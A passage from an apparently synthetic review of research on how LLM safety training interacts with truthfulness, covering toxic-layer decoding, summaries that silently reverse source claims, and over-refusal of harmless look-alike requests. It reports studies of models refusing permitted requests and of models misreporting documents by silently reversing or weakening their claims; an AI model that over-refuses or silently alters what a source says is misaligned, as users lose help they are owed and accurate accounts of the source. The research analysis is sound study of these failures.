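DSCD uses three inner layers. The toxic layer is the one whose activity differs most between a safe and an unsafe reply. The safety layer is the one whose predictions differ most from the toxic layer's, and the hallucination layer is the one whose predictions differ most from the output layer's. The method combines them into an estimate of what to avoid:

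q_B = q_H − q_S + q_T

where q_H, q_S and q_T are the predictions of the hallucination, safety and toxic layers. It then divides the output layer's probability for each plausible token by q_B and rescales the results. Suppose the output layer gives an insult and a neutral word 20% each, while q_B is 0.4 for the insult and 0.1 for the neutral word. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, so the neutral word becomes four times as likely as the insult.

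Dong and colleagues tested parts of the method on Llama-2-7b-chat to see what each layer contributes. They used SafeEdit, a set of harmful requests, some of them disguised, and a classifier judged whether the replies were safe.

| Layers suppressed | Safe replies, average of five tests | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 7.33 |
| Hallucination | 60.0% | 6.62 |
| Toxic | 61.7% | 6.22 |
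| Hallucination and toxic | 60.8% | 6.33 |
| Full method | 65.9% | 6.87 |

Dong and colleagues conclude from the 2.5-point gain in the second row that hallucinated knowledge contains a small amount of toxic content. The gain is too uncertain to support this. Safety improved on three of the five tests and got worse on two, in one case from 90% to 80%. Suppressing both layers was less effective than suppressing the toxic layer alone. The percentages suggest that the researchers used about 98 prompts per test for the hallucination layer and 210 for the original model, so the two rows may not cover the same prompts. Dong and colleagues themselves call this classifier inaccurate because it reacts to particular words rather than to the meaning of the reply.

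Even a reliable gain would be little evidence of shared internals. The "hallucination layer" is defined by its disagreement with the output layer, and nobody tested whether it produces hallucinations. In two of the three models studied, it was usually the embedding layer, which comes before most of the network's processing, so its predictions may be poor simply because they are unfinished. Dong and colleagues also found that the hallucination, safety and toxic layers can coincide, but a single layer handles many functions, so this is much weaker evidence than a shared head or neuron would be.

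The full method is a counterexample to a general trade-off between truthfulness and safety. It raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 19% to 20% for an uncensored Llama 2, from 43% to 48% for Qwen2 and from 6% to 11% for Mistral, and all three models also gave more safe replies on SafeEdit. The gains in truthfulness are small, apparently two, ten and ten more truthful answers respectively out of about 200.

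Only one of these tests concerned offensive wording. It gave the models an unfinished sentence that invites a swear word, and with DSCD they were on average 49% less likely to write that word. A test of one sentence can't show how the method affects toxic output in general.

### Rewards for correct answers

The RLFH, Binary RAR and TruthRL experiments didn't test harmful requests. The closest evidence from reinforcement learning comes from Zhan and colleagues' work on search, where rewarding correct answers made the model less safe with PPO but safer with GRPO. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily weaken refusals.

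The KL penalty in reinforcement learning discourages the drastic changes that strong steering can cause, but it measures change only on the training prompts. If these are all ordinary factual questions, the model's refusals can weaken without affecting the penalty. Developers can prevent this by including harmful requests among the training prompts, as Zhan and colleagues did when they added a safety reward.

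In a fair test, researchers would train one copy of a model with a factuality reward and another with an unrelated reward, such as one for writing valid JSON, until both had moved equally far from the starting model. They would then give both copies the same harmful requests and hostile messages, and count unsafe answers, refusals and insults separately. If the factuality copy gave more unsafe answers than the JSON copy, truthfulness would be a plausible cause. If both became equally unsafe, the cause would more likely be further training in general.

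## Whether making a model safer makes it less faithful

Safety training teaches a model not to write harmful or offensive text, but some tasks require it to report such text accurately. In one experiment, GPT-4o had to summarise a document claiming that same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children. The model wrote that a comprehensive international study had found no evidence of such harm. The summary is inoffensive, but it reverses the document's claim without telling the reader.

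Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, call this alignment-induced unfaithfulness. They call a model faithful if it follows its input or says openly when it doesn't. They distinguish the failure from hallucination because the model suppresses content in the document rather than adding to it. GPT-4o's summary is also a hallucination under the wider definition, which covers any statement the source doesn't support, because the document reports no such finding.

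### Summaries that change the source

Zahraei and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents with the help of a language model. Each document is about 264 words long and presents a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair differ only in that claim. One agrees with what a model presumably learned in training, for example that the Earth orbits the Sun, and the other contradicts it. The models had to summarise each document in one sentence.

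A summary counted as faithful if it stated the claim at full strength, with or without a separate note that the claim is wrong. A second language model did the labelling, and its verdicts matched the majority of five human annotators on all 100 replies in a sample. The main measure is the faithfulness gap:

gap = (share of faithful summaries when the claim fits the model's beliefs) − (share when it contradicts them)

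Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised 99.0% of the agreeable documents faithfully but only 66.7% of the contradicting ones. That gap of 32.3 points was the largest among the 22 model versions tested, and the smallest was 3.8 points. Larger models usually had larger gaps. Llama 3.1 had a gap of 7 points with 8 billion parameters and 26 points with 70 billion. The gap was close to zero on contested political, moral and scientific questions, so a model apparently changes a claim only when it has a firm belief about it.

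For two families of open models, the researchers could also measure the gap after each stage of training:

| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After final reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

DPO at least doubled the gap in every model. The final stage, which used rewards that a program can check, had little effect on the gap, probably because those rewards don't depend on whether a model reports a source accurately. DPO also made models' changes to the source harder to notice. When Tulu 3 70B summarised dangerous or prejudiced claims, the share of summaries that silently reversed the claim rose from 6% to 47%, while the share that weakened it rose from 2% to 5%.

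### Training without safety data

To test whether safety training causes the gap, Zahraei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with and without safety data. A language model searched the Tulu 3 training conversations for replies with a refusal, a warning, a moral argument or similar caution. The researchers removed the conversations containing these replies and repeated some of the others to keep the amount of data the same. In the table, the safety score averages several safety tests, and the last two columns give the gap in points.

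| Training | Safety score | Gap, dangerous or prejudiced claims | Gap, facts and maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, all data | 88.2 | 17.1 | 10.0 |
| Supervised, no safety data | 49.6 | 14.9 | 10.3 |
| DPO, all data | 80.1 | 40.4 | 20.8 |
| DPO, no safety data | 48.4 | 32.9 | 25.0 |

The paper describes the results as improvements in faithfulness of 2.2 points after supervised fine-tuning and 7.5 points after DPO. These figures are reductions in the gap, not increases in the share of faithful summaries. Removing the safety data closed about 13% of the gap after supervised fine-tuning and 19% after DPO, leaving most of it in place. With only one model per condition, the smaller change could easily be chance.

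Zahraei and colleagues call safety data a primary driver of unfaithfulness on these topics, which seems too strong. Comparing the last two columns gives a better argument for their view. After DPO on all the data, the gap for dangerous or prejudiced claims was 19.6 points larger than the gap for facts and maths. Without safety data, it was only 7.9 points larger. Safety data therefore seems to explain a good part of this difference, though the difference shrank partly because the gap for facts and maths grew.

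The gap for facts and maths must have a different cause, because a document claiming that the Sun orbits the Earth is harmless. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that models deviate from such documents mainly because they rely on their own knowledge. The same reliance probably accounts for part of the gap on dangerous topics, where claims such as "COVID-19 vaccines alter human DNA permanently" are false as well as harmful.

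Removing safety data is a poor remedy because it lowered the models' safety scores by 30 to 40 points. A more promising experiment changed only the DPO pairs, so that the faithful summary of an objectionable document was always the chosen reply. This reduced the gap for Tulu 3 8B from 21.6 points to 10.7. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the retrained model was still safe.

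They also scored pairs of faithful and unfaithful replies with the reward model from the Tulu 3 project. It gave the faithful reply the higher score in 97% of pairs on contested questions, but in only 50% on health misinformation and 23% on false factual claims. Training on these scores would give a model no incentive to report health misinformation accurately, and would reward it for correcting simple factual errors without being asked. However, these replies came from templates. When the researchers scored replies written by models, the results on dangerous and prejudiced claims were less favourable to faithfulness. One comparison found no significant preference. Another, which used replies from successive steps of DPO, found higher average scores for the unfaithful replies at every step. The difference was significant at all eight steps for OLMo 3 7B, but at only four of ten for Tulu 3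 8B.

### When softening a source is an error

Whether a model should repeat an offensive claim depends on what the user wants. Someone who asks "should I drink bleach?" wants advice, and the model should warn them even if a document says otherwise. If a reported post calls Muslims criminals, a moderator who asks what it says needs to know that, and a summary that turns the post into a plea for tolerance is useless. Zahraei and colleagues limit their claim to requests like the moderator's.

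Even there, a plain faithful summary can mislead, because the test documents describe studies that never took place. A reader who sees only "a large study confirmed that Hispanic people are lazier than White people" may believe it. A toxicity classifier would probably give this sentence a high score, and a fact-checker that searches Wikipedia would mark it as false. Both rewards would therefore favour a summary that reverses the claim, even though it misreports the document. Only a reward that compares the summary with the document would favour the faithful one.

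A model can resolve most of this conflict by reporting what a source says accurately and correcting it in a separate note. In one example, a model reported a document's claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and added in brackets that the claim contradicts established scientific evidence. An accurate report can still be offensive if the source is. A children's chatbot might reasonably decline to repeat a slur, but it should then say that it has left something out.

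The study's scoring is stricter than this. It tells the labelling model that "according to the document" weakens a claim, so a summary that merely attributes the claim to its source can count as unfaithful. Refusals also count as unfaithful, so they widen the gap as reversed claims do, even though a refusal doesn't deceive the reader the way a reversed claim does. On dangerous and prejudiced documents, Claude Sonnet refused 47% of the time and reversed the claim only 1% of the time, while Tulu 3 70B after DPO reversed it 47% of the time.

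Silent reversal may also be less common outside the test. On 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, seven models gave unfaithful summaries 37% to 46% of the time, but they reversed the claim in only two of 4,592 replies. They mostly hedged, for instance by writing that the poster "claims" something. For an anonymous post about a miracle cure, hedging arguably makes a better summary than repeating the claim as fact.

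Telling models to report only what the document says made some more faithful and others less so. The share of faithful summaries of contradicting documents rose from 79% to 96% for GPT-4o but fell from 87% to 80% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemma had often reported the claim and added a note, and the instruction banned notes as well as corrections. None of these tests used multi-turn conversations, where a user could ask the model whether it had changed anything.

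### Refusals that withhold true answers

Safety training also keeps accurate information from users when it leads to over-refusal. If a model refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon, tests of hallucination and toxicity record no failure, but the user doesn't get a true answer that the model could have given.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN TRUTH FROM FALSEHOOD*, explain why refusals spread to harmless questions. When training makes a reply more likely for one prompt, it also makes that reply more likely for other prompts, roughly in proportion to how similar their gradients are. For a small step of size η,

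change in log-probability of refusing x′ ≈ η · g(x′) · g(x)

where x is the harmful prompt in the training data, x′ is any other prompt, and g is the gradient of the log-probability of refusal. Suppose g is (3, 4) for "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?", (4, 3) for a harmless question about eliminating jobs at a company, and (4, −3) for a question about hurricanes. The products with the harmful prompt's gradient are 25, 24 and 0. A training step that teaches the model to refuse the first question therefore has almost the same effect on the second and none on the third. These vectors are invented, but Lu and colleagues estimated the real similarities and found that harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes stayed close throughout safety training.

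Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, found the same effect by having GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of harmful training prompts. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open the cabinet "legally and securely". Before safety training, an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 4% of these harmless versions. After supervised training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and it still refused 71% when ordinary instructions made up most of the training objective. The model had learned to associate refusal with filing cabinets and offices as well as with theft. This is similar to the error in a toxicity classifier that treats the names of minorities as signs of abuse.

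As a remedy, Xue and colleagues paired the edited requests with helpful answers and used these pairs as the harmless part of the training data. They compared this with a general set of about 22,000 instructions, although they had only 248 pairs of their own. They tried both supervised fine-tuning and PPO with a rule-based reward for safe replies:

| Training of uncensored Llama 3 | Refused, school maths | Refused, harmless look-alikes | Not refused, harmful requests |
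|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 16.8% | 84.6% |
| Supervised, general instructions | 95.8% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Supervised, edited requests | 1.0% | 59.2% | 2.1% |
| PPO, general instructions | 0% | 98.5% | 0.3% |
| PPO, edited requests | 0% | 57.1% | 9.7% |

With general instructions, supervised training made the model refuse nearly every maths problem, while PPO didn't affect maths. This suggests that reinforcement learning spreads refusal less widely, perhaps because it adjusts replies the model already gives and a KL penalty limits the change. But PPO did no better on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as those in the third column. The edited requests cut refusals of these questions by about 40 percentage points with either method, but also made the PPO model more likely to answer harmful requests. On another set of harmful requests, the share it didn't refuse rose from 8% to 25%.

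Lu and colleagues' remedy is to train roughly the lower half of the network, before safety training, to represent harmful prompts differently from harmless look-alikes. Safety training on the harmful prompts should then have less effect on how the model answers the harmless ones. With ordinary safety training alone, Qwen2.5-7B answered 34% of the look-alikes in OR-Bench. With the added stage it answered 71%, and its share of safe replies to harmful prompts hardly changed, from 95% to 94%. Llama 3 8B went from answering 59% of the look-alikes to 85%, while its share of safe replies fell from 93% to 91%.

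The remedy may reduce a model's knowledge. Llama's accuracy fell from 45% to 39% on one test of science questions and from 56% to 51% on another. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 47% to 44% on the first but rose from 51% to 59% on the second. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly protect stored facts. A model that refuses less and knows less could hallucinate more, but they didn't check whether the answers to questions it had previously refused were true. They counted any reply without typical refusal phrases as an answer.

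### The wording of refusals

The spread of refusals also depends on how the training examples phrase them. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split safe replies into a stock sentence, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason for refusing. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests, varying only the replies to the harmful ones. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

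| Replies to harmful requests in training | Answered, harmless look-alikes | Complied, AdvBench | Complied, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence and reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |

The model trained only on reasons told a user who wanted to blow up a house that this is illegal and dangerous, and told a user who wanted to blow up a balloon how to do it. The model trained on both the stock refusal and the reason refused both requests. Kim and Kim argue that a stock refusal fits any harmful request equally well, so the model learns to produce it in response to surface features such as "blow up", whereas a reason has to fit the particular request. Reasons that named the requested act worked better still, and the model trained on them answered 80% of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

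The small rise in compliance on MaliciousInstruct, from 2% to 6%, is a drawback, and Mistral 7B showed a similar rise, from 0% to 6%. On four sets of disguised harmful requests, however, the models trained on reasons alone did about as well as those trained on both parts. Kim and Kim's experiments use supervised fine-tuning, but the finding matters for reinforcement learning too, because a reward based on stock phrases will train the model to use them.

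### "I won't" and "I don't know"

Researchers often detect refusals by searching for phrases that don't always distinguish refusal from abstention. To track the probability of refusal during training, Lu and colleagues added up the probabilities of a list of typical openings. Besides "I cannot", the list includes "No," and "It is not accurate", which could begin a correction, and a phrase about lacking access to something, which could begin an admission of ignorance. A rise in the total can therefore mean that the model has become more likely to refuse for safety reasons, to contradict the user, or to say that it doesn't know.

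Treating all three as refusals can make a harmful change look like an improvement. Suppose a model declines 200 of 1,000 harmless questions, 150 because it doesn't know the answer and 50 because it wrongly suspects danger. Developers then train it to decline less, and it starts to guess on 100 of the 150 questions it can't answer. If a tenth of the guesses are right, it gives ten more true answers and 90 more false ones. Its refusal rate has fallen from 20% to 10%, but it still wrongly refuses the same 50 questions.

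The same confusion in a reward teaches the model to give the wrong explanation for declining. A safety reward that gives the same score for any kind of declining rates "I don't know how to make that poison" as highly as "I won't help with that". If the model does know, the first reply is false, so the reward encourages a hallucination. Conversely, suppose a user asks about Storyhouse, a bookstore that doesn't exist. A reward that accepts any kind of declining as abstention rates "I can't help with that" as highly as "I know of no such shop", but the first reply doesn't help the user, who may keep looking for the shop.

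Separate labels would prevent both errors. On harmless questions, developers could give +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know", and −1 for a wrong answer or a refusal, which extends the three-valued reward that Wei and colleagues used for abstention. On harmful requests, they could reward a refusal or a safe partial answer, but not a false claim of ignorance. The grader would have to judge why a model declined, which it can't do by matching a list of phrases.

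The evidence on whether refusal and abstention change together is mixed. Reinforcement learning made Sparrow abstain less on ambiguous questions, yet the trained system also refused some harmless requests. These refusals are examples, not a measured rate, but they suggest that a model can become too ready to answer ambiguous questions while also becoming too ready to refuse harmless requests. The shared neurons in *H-Neurons* suggest that refusal and abstention do change together, although that evidence concerns challenging false premises, which isn't quite the same as admitting ignorance. The shared attention heads that Mahmoud and colleagues found don't settle the question either, because their hallucination test didn't offer "I don't know" as an answer.

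However, a model can apply either habit too widely. A Llama model that Wei and colleagues trained to say "I don't know" on factual questions abstained on 91% of school maths problems, and Xue and colleagues' supervised model refused 96% of such problems. An experimenter who counted only declined problems could miss that the models need different practice, the first at recognising what it knows and the second at recognising what is harmless.

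### Rewarding safe partial answers

Many questions have a true and useful answer that isn't dangerous. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a post about its training of GPT-5, gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for a holiday or a school project, or may want to build explosives. A model that can only comply or refuse has to guess the user's purpose, and if it guesses wrong, it either helps someone build explosives or withholds information from someone with a harmless purpose.

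The accompanying paper, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), argues that training a model to make this choice works well for openly malicious requests but badly when the user's intent is unclear. The paper proposes judging the model's reply instead of the user. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to reason about OpenAI's written safety policies. Reinforcement learning then rewards helpfulness and penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity. The reward covers both direct help with the request and indirect help, such as pointing the user toward a safe alternative.

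An invented example shows how such a reward differs from one for refusing. Suppose a reply earns up to 1 point for helpfulness and loses up to 2 for severity:

| Reply to the fireworks question | Helpfulness | Severity penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for an igniter | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation, and advice to hire a licensed operator | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
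| The same explanation with one detail too many | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The general explanation scores highest, so training moves the model toward it and away from the bare refusal. The graded penalty also takes less off the score for one careless detail than for full instructions. But with these weights the careless reply still scores higher than a refusal, so developers have to set the penalty high enough for mistakes that matter.

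OpenAI compared GPT-5 with o3, an earlier model trained to refuse. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, GPT-5 was safer on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. The two models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show how much the new reward contributed. OpenAI reports the same three improvements in its controlled experiments, which are better evidence. But OpenAI was testing its own method, so an outside replication would make the results more convincing.

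Safe-completion training has an advantage for truthfulness because the model no longer has to choose between saying too much and saying nothing. But it also creates more opportunities for error, since a general explanation of fireworks contains several claims that could be wrong, while a refusal contains none. If the helpfulness grader can't check facts, it might give a confident but false figure for the ignition energy the same 0.6 as a correct one. Zhan and colleagues' search experiment had the same weakness. Developers could add a reward that compares the partial answer with retrieved documents, as some training against hallucination does.

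Refusals can also be made more informative. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes steering a model's internal activity so that it still refuses harmful requests but explains why and offers a constructive alternative. This suits openly malicious requests better than ambiguous ones. A pupil who asks about fireworks, for example, would get a polite explanation of the refusal and perhaps a useful suggestion, but not an answer.
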